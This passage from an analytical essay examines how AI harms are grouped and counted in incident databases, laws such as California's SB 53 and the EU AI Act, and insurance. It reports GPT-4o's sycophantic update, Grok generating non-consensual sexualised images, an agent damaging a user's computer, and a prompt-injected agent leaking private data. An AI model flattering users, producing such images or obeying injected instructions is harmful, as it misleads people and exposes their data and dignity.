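The count can therefore depend on whether journalists identify the AI product involved. Suppose the same voice-cloning product is used in two similar scams. If journalists identify it both times, the database can treat the second scam as a variant of the first; otherwise, it will usually list two incidents.

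A bank can have a similar problem when it doesn't know the cause of a loss, but it can investigate its own records, while AIID editors mostly depend on what others have published.

### Campaigns and their parts

An influence operation or a series of scams can involve thousands of posts and payments. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to record a coordinated campaign as one incident if its actors, tools, targets and objective are the same. They also allow a separate incident for one part of the campaign if a separate record would be useful, for example because that part has its own date, victim or consequences. The same article can support both incidents, and editors should link the two records.

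They advise against creating records "merely to multiply records for every post, image, transaction, or target". But they call their rules defaults, which an editor can set aside if following them literally would misrepresent the evidence or make a record inaccurate or hard to understand. An editor who changes an incident's boundary for one of these reasons should leave a brief note.

If a bank recorded a scandal and one of its parts as two losses, it would count some of the money twice. The AIID allows this overlap because its editors want readers to be able to find both a campaign and a notable event within it. This suits an archive, but a researcher who adds up the records will count some harms twice. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat the database as a complete statistical census.

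Older records show how hard it is to apply one rule to every case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the whole scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each family. It also isn't clear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care.

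Paeth and colleagues also note that accidents involving the same models of autonomous vehicle have separate records. Yet the database has a single record, "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes", with 22 reports. A researcher who counts crashes by counting records will therefore get a figure that depends partly on how journalists grouped the crashes.

Some mass harms may not count as incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues said that the AIID chose to include harms that spread across society and might be invisible in any one person's case. But under the 2026 guide, a study that reports only a general pattern, without identifiable events, counts as an "issue", not an incident. A harm to thousands of people can count as thousands of incidents, one or none, depending on how the source describes it.

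### How the OECD monitor divides the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It relies on software rather than submissions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the process:

1. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles that appear to cover the same AI-related event.
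2. Large language models sort each cluster into incidents, hazards or unrelated material. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.
3. The system works with a rolling four-day window, so related articles that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries.

The OECD's definition is broad enough to include a series of events in one incident, but its monitor's software processes four days of news at a time and can easily miss that a later report concerns the same failure. Suppose a newspaper reports a faulty medical chatbot on 1 March, a regulator opens an investigation on 12 March, and a patient sues on 20 May. An AIID editor should attach articles about all three events to one incident, while the OECD monitor could create three incidents.

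Mengesha and colleagues found that the software also admits some stories that don't describe a single event, including accounts of possible vulnerabilities, explanations of general patterns and stories that combine several cases. The monitor could count such an article as a new incident even if it already has entries for the cases the article discusses.

Human selection has weaknesses too. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and most contributors they heard about submitted articles they happened to read. The AIID is better at keeping later news in the same record, but a relatively small group decides much of what reaches its editors.

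### Comparing the totals

The available totals count different things:

| Date | What the figure counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Reports in the AIID | 5,499 |
| March 2026 | Incidents in the AIID | 1,366 |
| Spring 2026 | Incidents in the AIID | 1,460 |
| Spring 2026 | Incidents in the OECD monitor | 9,218 |
| Spring 2026 | Hazards in the OECD monitor | 5,312 |
| September 2026 | Incidents after a study merged three databases | 9,001 |

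*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the March figures from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The AIID had an average of about four reports per incident, so a headline that counted reports as incidents would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold.

In the spring figures, which come from Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD monitor had 6.3 times as many incidents as the AIID, or about ten times as many entries if hazards are included. These ratios don't measure the difference in harm, because the two databases count differently. The OECD monitor may cover more of the world's news, but it also splits some events into several entries and includes general stories. The AIID counts near harms as incidents, and some of those might be hazards under the OECD's definition.

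### Merging three databases

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AIID and the OECD monitor with the AIAAIC Repository, another human-edited collection of AI incidents and controversies, and tried to remove the duplicates. They wanted to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems went on to cause.

They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. Among OECD events that neither of the other databases covered, a language model then removed those that involved no actual harm or in which AI played no real role. Software grouped the remaining records into candidate clusters if their dates fell within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries used similar words. Finally, a language model divided each cluster into incidents.

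The model had instructions to merge reports of the same occurrence or continuous episode, along with investigations, lawsuits and other responses to it. It had to keep similar harms by different companies separate, as well as articles about general trends. When unsure, it had to keep records separate, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

That reasoning works well for a catalogue, since a later editor can remove a duplicate, but less well for measuring how much harm one cause can do. If editors fail to merge records of harms with a common cause, the records remain but the link between them is lost. The database then shows more events than occurred and makes each one look smaller.

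The model also could not merge two records from the AIID or AIAAIC in the main grouping step. Allmendinger and colleagues checked likely duplicates among those records separately. Whenever the model classified a pair as the same incident, they ran two more checks and used the majority decision of the three. This makes a mistaken merge less likely, but it applies a stricter test to merging than to keeping records apart.

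The result was 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the two human-edited databases, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The 6,129 is a third lower than the monitor's own total from the spring. This drop does not measure how often the monitor splits an event, because it comes from removing unsuitable entries and events the other databases already covered, as well as from merging duplicates.

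The OECD's 6,129 entries still make up more than two-thirds of the merged total. If a fifth of them were duplicates that the model had failed to merge, the total would fall to about 7,800. That share is invented, but it illustrates how much an instruction for uncertain cases could change the total.

Grouping could also affect the study's main result. Among 1,901 incidents that could be matched to company filings, half involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Each incident counts equally toward that share, so an event still split into three incidents counts three times. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how their results changed with the incident dates and with broader risk categories, among other things, but none of the five robustness checks in their appendix uses a different grouping rule.

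### The sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The episode involved one system and one type of request, but it produced a very large number of images and led to investigations and lawsuits in several countries.

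The AI Incident Database's main record, *Incident 1329*, is dated 25 December 2025. By December 2026, editors had attached 29 reports to it, including articles about official investigations, the restrictions X introduced in January, the continued use of the separate Grok app, and a British lawmaker's lawsuit, reported in July. The database counts all of this as one incident, as the guide recommends.

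Two related records show how editors use their freedom to separate events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1385* concerns users who asked Grok to sexualise photographs of Renée Good after an immigration agent killed her in Minneapolis. An editor's note calls Incident 1385 part of Incident 1329, and its only report is attached to both. The database's *Abuse survivors* page lists Incident 1511, in which users asked Grok to reveal the faces of children and women in photographs from the Epstein files. The investigative group Bellingcat reviewed 31 such requests and found that Grok had generated images for 27.

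Separating the Renée Good case also changed its category. Software classified the main incident under exposure to toxic content, but the Good record under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A count of incidents by type of risk would therefore include the same images in two categories.

The OECD monitor has at least eleven entries from 2026 on sexualised images made with Grok:

- 2 January: *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry*
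- 3 January: *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images*
- 5 January: *EU Investigates Grok AI for Generating Illegal Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse Content*
- 7 January: *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers Global Backlash*
- 8 January: *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action*
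- 21 January: *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content*
- 23 January: *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*
- 3 February: *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions*
- 3 February: *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation*
- 10 February: *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals*
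- 15 July: *xAI Sues User for Creating Child Sexual Abuse Deepfakes with Grok AI*

The four-day window can explain only some of these entries. The first five appeared within a week, only one or two days apart. Articles from 9 January about new limits on Grok's image tool appear under the OECD entries of both 5 and 7 January, so the clustering software evidently split one story between two entries.

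Some entries deserve a separate place, such as the July entry on xAI's lawsuit against a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. The alleged victims are specific to his case, so an AIID editor might also give it its own record. The entry about images that continued to appear after the restrictions is harder to classify. It could be a later stage of the January episode, or a new failure because the company had supposedly fixed the old one.

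The two databases also divide the episode differently. The OECD entry of 10 February covers both the sexualised images and the attempts to reveal the faces of abuse survivors, which the AIID treats as separate incidents. Reproducing the AIID's records from the OECD entries would therefore require splitting at least one entry as well as merging others.

The merging study's rules should combine most of these entries, since they describe a continuous episode and the responses to it. The January and February entries all fall within 45 days of each other. The July lawsuit came more than five months later, so it would be merged with them only if it shared an article with another record or a later check linked it to them.

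### How many images there were

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 posts and another to identify sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

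The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X, examined a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and estimated from this that 3,002,712 of about 4.6 million images were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies a little over 23,000 in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days.

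Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. With a sample of 20,000, the 95% margin of error on CCDH's overall figure is about 30,000 images. The larger estimate also includes men and children, covers two more days, and counts anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

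Neither estimate measures the number of victims. One person can appear in many images. For comparison, the deepfake site Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 for each person. CCDH's criteria, as Conger and colleagues describe them, also did not include whether the person was real or had consented, but the OECD entry of 23 January calls all 3 million images non-consensual.

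The same episode can therefore produce any of these counts:

| What counts as one event | Number of events |
|---|---|
| The whole episode, as in the AIID's main record | 1 |
| Each of the three AIID records | 3 |
| Each OECD entry found | at least 11 |
| Each sexualised image of a child, by CCDH's estimate | about 23,000 |
| Each sexualised image of a woman, by Conger and colleagues' estimate | at least 1.8 million |
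| Each sexualised image of anyone, by CCDH's estimate | about 3 million |

The images should not be treated as independent events, because decisions by the company and its owner affected millions of them at once, just as a court ruling or deadline affected millions of PPI complaints. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, compared with the 4.4 million that followed. The number fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January.

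The AIID's single main record represents this common cause better than eleven OECD entries do. But it gives the episode the same weight as a law firm's court filing with invented citations, which also counts as one incident. An incident count from either database can't show that the Grok episode was unusually large.

### California's single-incident threshold

Database editors can revise an incident's boundary later, but a company deciding whether to report an incident may face a legal deadline. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

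The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must be "arising from a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
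- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words about a single incident come after both thresholds, so they most naturally apply to both. The act does not define a single incident, and it has no rule like the one in the sample bank policy, which treats typhoon damage within 72 hours as one loss.

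Suppose copies of one model attack the computer systems of six hospitals without meaningful human oversight, and 12 patients at each hospital suffer serious injuries. In another case, copies of a model steal an average of $30,000 from each of 40,000 people, spread equally across ten countries. The outcome depends on what counts as the incident:

| What counts as one incident | Largest incident | Does it pass a threshold? |
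|---|---|---|
| The attacks on all six hospitals | 72 people seriously injured | Yes |
| The attack on each hospital | 12 people seriously injured | No |
| All 40,000 thefts | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| The thefts in each country | $120 million | No |
| Each theft | $30,000 | No |

A regulator could argue that the hospital attacks were one incident because the same flaw in the model caused them all. The developer could reply that each attack had its own target, date and victims. The courts faced a similar question in the dispute over Lloyds TSB's pensions, when they had to decide whether poor training made 22,000 claims a related series. Like a bank, the developer has an incentive to count the attacks separately, since smaller incidents could keep it below the threshold.

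SB 53 also requires a report when loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. If that happened at the hospitals, the developer would have to report it regardless of how the attacks were grouped. The thefts injured nobody, so whether they were reportable could depend on how they were grouped.

Grouping can't bring every mass harm within California's definition of catastrophic risk. Even 3 million Grok images counted as a single incident would probably not meet it, because the images did not involve a weapon, an escape from control or an AI system acting without human direction (users requested each image).

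### New York and the European Union

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the New York legislature passed in 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a powerful model. It did not refer to a single incident, so a regulator could have argued for adding up harms from separate events if they came from the same model.

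The six hospital attacks would still have fallen short, because they caused 72 injuries, fewer than the 100 required. But the 40,000 thefts could have passed the $1 billion threshold without anyone showing that they formed one incident, provided they met the act's other conditions. Later amendments brought New York's definitions much closer to California's. The act takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state requires companies to make the reports public.

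The European Union's AI Act avoids a minimum number of victims. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

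A single death is enough to require a report under the act. If a faulty diagnostic system causes 60 deaths at 60 hospitals, grouping them changes the number of incidents from 60 to one but does not remove the duty to report. Grouping could matter more for harm to property, since the act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm. If a system wrongly takes €300 from each of 10,000 people, the harm can be counted as 10,000 small losses or as one loss of €3 million.

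The word "indirectly" allows for other steps between an AI system's error and the harm. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. The AI system can still be the source of a serious incident even though the doctor chose the treatment. This suggests grouping harms by the software error they share rather than by each doctor's decision.

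The AI Act also contains something close to an explicit grouping rule. Its definition of "widespread infringement" includes breaches with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states and that harm people's collective interests. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is usually 15 days, but it is two days for a widespread infringement.

Suppose a company's recruitment software unlawfully rejects applicants in France, Germany and Italy. If the company treats each country as a separate problem, it may assume it has 15 days to report each one, but it has only two days if the breaches together count as a widespread infringement. Here grouping shortens the reporting deadline, even when each breach is reportable on its own.

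Separate reporting can also split an event again after a company has grouped it. Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems report to national authorities, while providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish these reports. If a flaw in a general-purpose model causes harm through a medical product, the providers of the model and the product could report it to different offices.

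### The proposed US federal rules

The US bill H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, is meant to define terms such as vulnerability, failure, accident, hazard and safety incident, and to create a path towards federal reporting, according to McGregor (2026) in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. He expects a difficult political fight over the definitions and thresholds.

McGregor, who founded the AIID, thinks governments should begin with security incidents because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. Records of harm are more contentious, since people suing a company could use its own account of what went wrong as evidence. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Those files may contain the individual harms that public databases lack, but a common definition of an incident would not by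 itself make companies share them.

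## Whether the banking method and its lesson carry over to AI harms

Banks group harms that share a cause because such harms tend to happen together. This lesson applies to AI at least as well as to banking, because millions of people can use copies of the same faulty model at once. But the banks' method of estimating the worst year in a thousand is much harder to apply to AI.

The banking method needs a common unit of harm, a complete list of individual harms, a grouping rule that people agree on before they see the result, enough events to fit a curve, and a process stable enough that past events help predict next year's. Banks meet the first two conditions but struggle with the other three. AI harms in general meet none of them, although a few narrow areas nearly meet one or two.

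### Copies of one model share its faults

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

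OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Fewer people than that will have used the update in the few days before its withdrawal, and there is no reliable count of how many were harmed. But everyone who received the update had a chatbot with the same fault.

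Grouping harms changes the estimate for bad years. Suppose a developer releases 12 updates a year, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of a serious flaw that harms 1,000 people. On average, 600 people a year are harmed. A forecaster who treats each harm as independent would estimate that about 680 people are harmed in the worst year in a thousand. But the harms come 1,000 at a time, and the chance of four or more flawed updates in a year is about 0.2%, so the worst year in a thousand has 4,000.

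In this example, more than half of years have no flawed update, so a year without harm would be weak evidence that the developer's testing worked. A forecaster who assumed the harms were independent would expect some every year and could easily treat a year without any as stronger evidence than it is.

A flawed update can harm many users at once even if they have little in common. Whether a flattering answer hurts someone depends on that person's circumstances, which are mostly unrelated to anyone else's, but the flaw raises the risk for all users on the same day. Withdrawing the update lowers the risk for all of them too, so the size of the event depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices the flaw.

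People can add to the dependence. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay for a risk prize, argues that employees who defer to AI even when it is wrong start to make the same mistakes at the same time. Average decisions could then improve while rare losses became larger.

### What insurers say about correlated losses

Insurers have a direct interest in this question because they rely on most clients not having accidents at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes independent losses among six criteria for an insurable risk. The researchers compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The clearest new problem they found was reliance on a few large models, since one failure at a model's developer could lead to claims from many companies.

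They also cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one client. But insurers can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many clients.

In late 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* adds that WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any use of AI, and that AIG told Illinois regulators that claims would probably increase.

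Chubb took a narrower approach. According to the Marketing AI Institute, it agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents, in which one model failure affects many clients at once. To apply that exclusion, Chubb needs a grouping rule to decide which losses came from the same failure.

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, face the same problem on a larger scale. The Insurance Business article *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes concern that AI exposures could build up across the policies that insurers pass on to reinsurers. A report by Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla, quoted in Asia Insurance Review, advises underwriters to check how much their clients depend on the same models.

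A rule that groups AI harms by provider may miss harms that are linked in other ways. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports on a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes two ways losses can spread. Concentration means that many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. For example, two medical chatbots from rival developers might give the same bad advice because both learned it from the same websites.

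These are mostly warnings about correlated AI losses that could happen, not reports of losses that insurers have already paid. Zurich's study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with its own executives. One of its examples of shared dependence is the global IT outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. The outage was not directly related to AI, but it spread much as a faulty model update would.

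Insurers also have a commercial reason to exclude a risk they can't price, and their responses to AI vary. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI. Still, an insurer that excludes a risk gives up premiums, so the exclusions are some evidence that insurers take correlated losses seriously, though not of how large those losses would be.

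### Deaths, distress and money

AI harms such as deaths, wrongful arrests and distress have no common unit. An analyst can put a price on each, but the prices chosen affect which event is largest. Suppose one AI failure kills three people and another costs 10,000 people $2,000 each, or $20 million in total. The financial failure is larger if the analyst values a life at $5 million, but the fatal one is larger at $10 million.

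Analyzing one type of harm at a time avoids the problem if that type has a natural unit. Fraud losses are measured in money, and deaths can be counted. But a curve fitted to fraud losses gives no information about deaths, and most types of AI harm have no such unit.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which adds classifications to the AIID's incidents, uses ratings from 0 to 5 instead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of June 2026. Each incident has ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm, and separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

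Giudici and colleagues treat the ratings as an order, because nothing shows that the steps between them are equal. This rules out most of what a bank does with its losses:

- Ratings can't be added. Two incidents rated 2 don't make one incident rated 4, so anyone who merges them has to judge the severity again.
- Ratings have no tail exponent, because a harm rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one rated 2.
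- The scale stops at 5, so it can't describe a future event that is far worse than any on record.

Statistics that respect the order of the ratings can still be easy to misread. Giudici and colleagues first measured how far the ratings of direct harm leaned towards the top of the scale, and environmental harm ranked last of the ten kinds. But it ranked first on their two main measures of concentration, which combine direct, indirect and inferred harm. Those measures show how unevenly incidents are spread across the rating levels, so a high value can mean that nearly all incidents have the same low rating. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity or more victims.

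Some researchers turn ratings into numbers by choosing weights. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, did this for 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID from 2014 to 2025:

| Rating | Incidents | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 33 | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 39 | 3 | 117 |
| Substantial | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Severe | 0 | 50 | 0 |

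So 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, and the three substantial ones made up a sixth of the total weight. The incidents included well-known fatal crashes, such as the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, but none of these was rated severe. One of the three substantial incidents was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software.

Abraham and colleagues explain that the ratings came from a field about national-security impact, which seems to reflect regulatory or social consequences more than physical injury. If the raters had classed just the Uber crash and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash as severe, those two incidents would account for more than a third of the total weight. The apparent lack of severe incidents therefore provides little information about the tail of physical harm.

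### A ledger and a collection of news reports

A bank knows about every refund it pays, but AI incident databases depend mostly on news reports and, according to Mengesha and colleagues, capture only a fraction of AI harms. They overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent harms that are gradual or widely spread.

There is rarely a way to check such a record, but California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month and the AIID up to four incidents. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.2.

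The gap exists partly because the AIID also covers other places and other types of incident. But news coverage can also rise while harm falls. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell to almost zero, while the number of AIID incidents rose slightly in the following months because of the publicity.

The effect on a tail estimate depends on which events are missing. If journalists missed half of all events regardless of size, a forecaster would underestimate the frequency by half but still estimate the tail exponent correctly. In practice, larger events are more likely to make the news. Suppose the true exponent is 1.5, and an event with four times as many victims is twice as likely to be reported. The exponent in the news record will then be about 1, at least up to the size at which nearly every event gets reported. Extrapolating from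 an exponent of 1 gives an infinite average event size, although the true average is finite.

Leaving out gradual harms can push the estimate the other way. A hiring tool that slightly disadvantages a million applicants may never produce a news story, so one of the largest events would be missing from the data.

The databases also mix incidents that involve a single harm with incidents estimated to contain thousands. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often AI systems had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in conversations with US users seeking support. They used a language model to search the AIID. It found two incidents in 2024, each involving one person. For 2025, it found 12 incidents and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

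Six of those 12 incidents were individual cases, so nearly all of the estimated harm came from the other six. These were three safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The apparent rise from two harms to at least 10,000 mostly reflects the publication of estimates covering many people. A forecaster who fitted a curve to these 12 incidents would treat a few such estimates as enormous single events.

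Insurance claims record losses in money, but Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because many losses fall under cyber, liability or directors' insurance. For example, the same invented legal citation could lead to a claim for professional negligence or for a technology error. Chubb likewise tells risk managers to expect many AI incidents to look like familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice.

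### Few large events and no published curve

The MIT tracker has 1,498 incidents, far more than a bank with 30 grouped losses, but an estimate of tail risk depends on the largest events, and only ten incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm. Even if someone knew the cost of each and the usual formula gave a tail exponent of 1.2, the approximate 95% range would run from 0.46 to 1.94. An exponent of 0.46 implies an infinite average loss, while 1.94 implies a finite average and is just below 2, the threshold above which the variance is also finite. Grouping the incidents by release or developer could leave fewer than ten events with the top rating.

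As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a fat-tailed curve fitted to the sizes of AI incidents, under any grouping rule. AI therefore has no equivalent of the tail exponents that researchers have estimated for banks.

The closest equivalent for AI is *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which rated the severity of wrong answers from 21 language models on a scale with eight positive levels. Neither a plain power law nor a lognormal curve was the best fit for any model. For 17 of them, the best curve fell more slowly than an exponential, so severe errors were more common than a thin-tailed curve would suggest. The study makes no stronger claim, because a scale with a maximum can't show what happens far out in a tail.

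It also measures the severity of an error in a single answer, whereas the size of an incident depends on how many people receive such answers and act on them.

Cyberattacks may be a closer comparison to AI harms, because both spread through shared software. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fitted a power law to cyber events, measuring their size by a weighted count of victims. The tail exponent was 0.74 (the paper gives it as 1.74, using the convention that adds 1). Under this fit, events at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare, and the average size is infinite. The data were consistent with a power law, but that doesn't rule out other curves.

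There is no direct evidence that AI incidents have the same exponent, and a chatbot that gives bad advice reaches people differently from a virus. If the exponent were the same, a record of a few years would probably contain nothing close to the worst possible event. A weighted count of victims also doesn't measure how badly each person suffered.

### Whether past events are a guide to next year

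Past losses can be a poor guide to future ones even when analysts have a common unit and a reasonable number of events, as happened with nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) studied accidents that caused more than $20 million of damage. The 44 accidents before 1980 had a thin tail, but the 59 after 1980 had a very fat one, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6. An analyst who fitted a curve in 1980 would have had more events than a typical bank has for conduct risk, but would still have badly underestimated how severe later accidents could be.

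AI systems change faster than power stations. The Lockton Re and Armilla report describes rapid model updates, new designs and shifts in how companies deploy them. The faulty GPT-4o update was in use for only a few days, so next year's failures will come from different software. Past failures may still be evidence of how well a developer tests its updates, but developers also change their testing, often because of an earlier failure.

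Growth in use can be just as important. Abraham and colleagues report that autonomous vehicle deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the period they studied. For the years with mileage data, they counted 39 incidents and 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. If that rate held and the cars drove ten times as far next year, a forecast based on past yearly counts would be about ten times too low.

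A larger user base can increase the size of the worst event as well as the number of events. If a chatbot has ten times as many users as before, the same flaw can harm ten times as many people before anyone notices. Past events are then too small to represent future ones unless analysts adjust for exposure.

Adjusting for exposure is difficult when nobody measures it. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents between 2017 and 2025, using the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough measure of exposure. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, although the raw number of incidents didn't surge until 2023. The exact date depends on how well GitHub popularity tracks actual use, but whatever the date, a forecast based on the years before 2022, when there were few incidents, would have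 been far too low.

The harm per user can also change. AI agents can make purchases, edit files and run software, while an ordinary chatbot mostly produces text. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an agent that had access to a user's computer, made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A flawed release of such an agent could directly damage many computers at once, a risk that records of bad chatbot answers can hardly measure.

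### Which cause counts as the originating event

The case for grouping depends on shared causes, but an AI harm usually has several causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved problem. It raises the same question about harm that one model causes across many people or many separate deployments.

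Ezell and colleagues describe a chain of three kinds of cause. System factors include training data and design choices, contextual factors include the task and the information an agent receives, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent understands or acts on that information. Suppose a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger. An investigator could trace the harm to the developer's weak filtering of inputs or to the web page. Tracing it to the filtering groups it with every attack that exploited that weakness, while tracing it to the page groups it only with attacks from that page.

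Suppose one model contributes to harm to 10,000 people in a year, across five releases and 400 companies that use it in their products. The largest event could have any of these sizes:

| Originating event | Argument for it | Number of events | Largest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | All releases share most of their training | 1 | 10,000 people |
| The release | One faulty update caused a surge in harm | 5 | 6,000 people |
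| The deployer's decision | A company used the model for a task it handled badly | 400 | 1,500 people |
| The user's act | No harm would have occurred without the user's request | 10,000 | 1 person |

The largest event strongly influences a fitted curve, so the choice of how to group harms can affect the tail-risk estimate more than any later statistical decision. Banks face the same difficulty with regional launches and individual contracts. But a bank controls its sales process, while the developer, deployer and user of an AI model are often three separate parties.

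The GPT-4o update shows why it can be hard to identify the originating event. OpenAI wrote that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", which implies that earlier versions already flattered users to some extent. A person harmed on 20 April and another harmed on 27 April belong to different events if the originating event is the release, but to the same event if it is the model. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial, so even the release had no single obvious fault.

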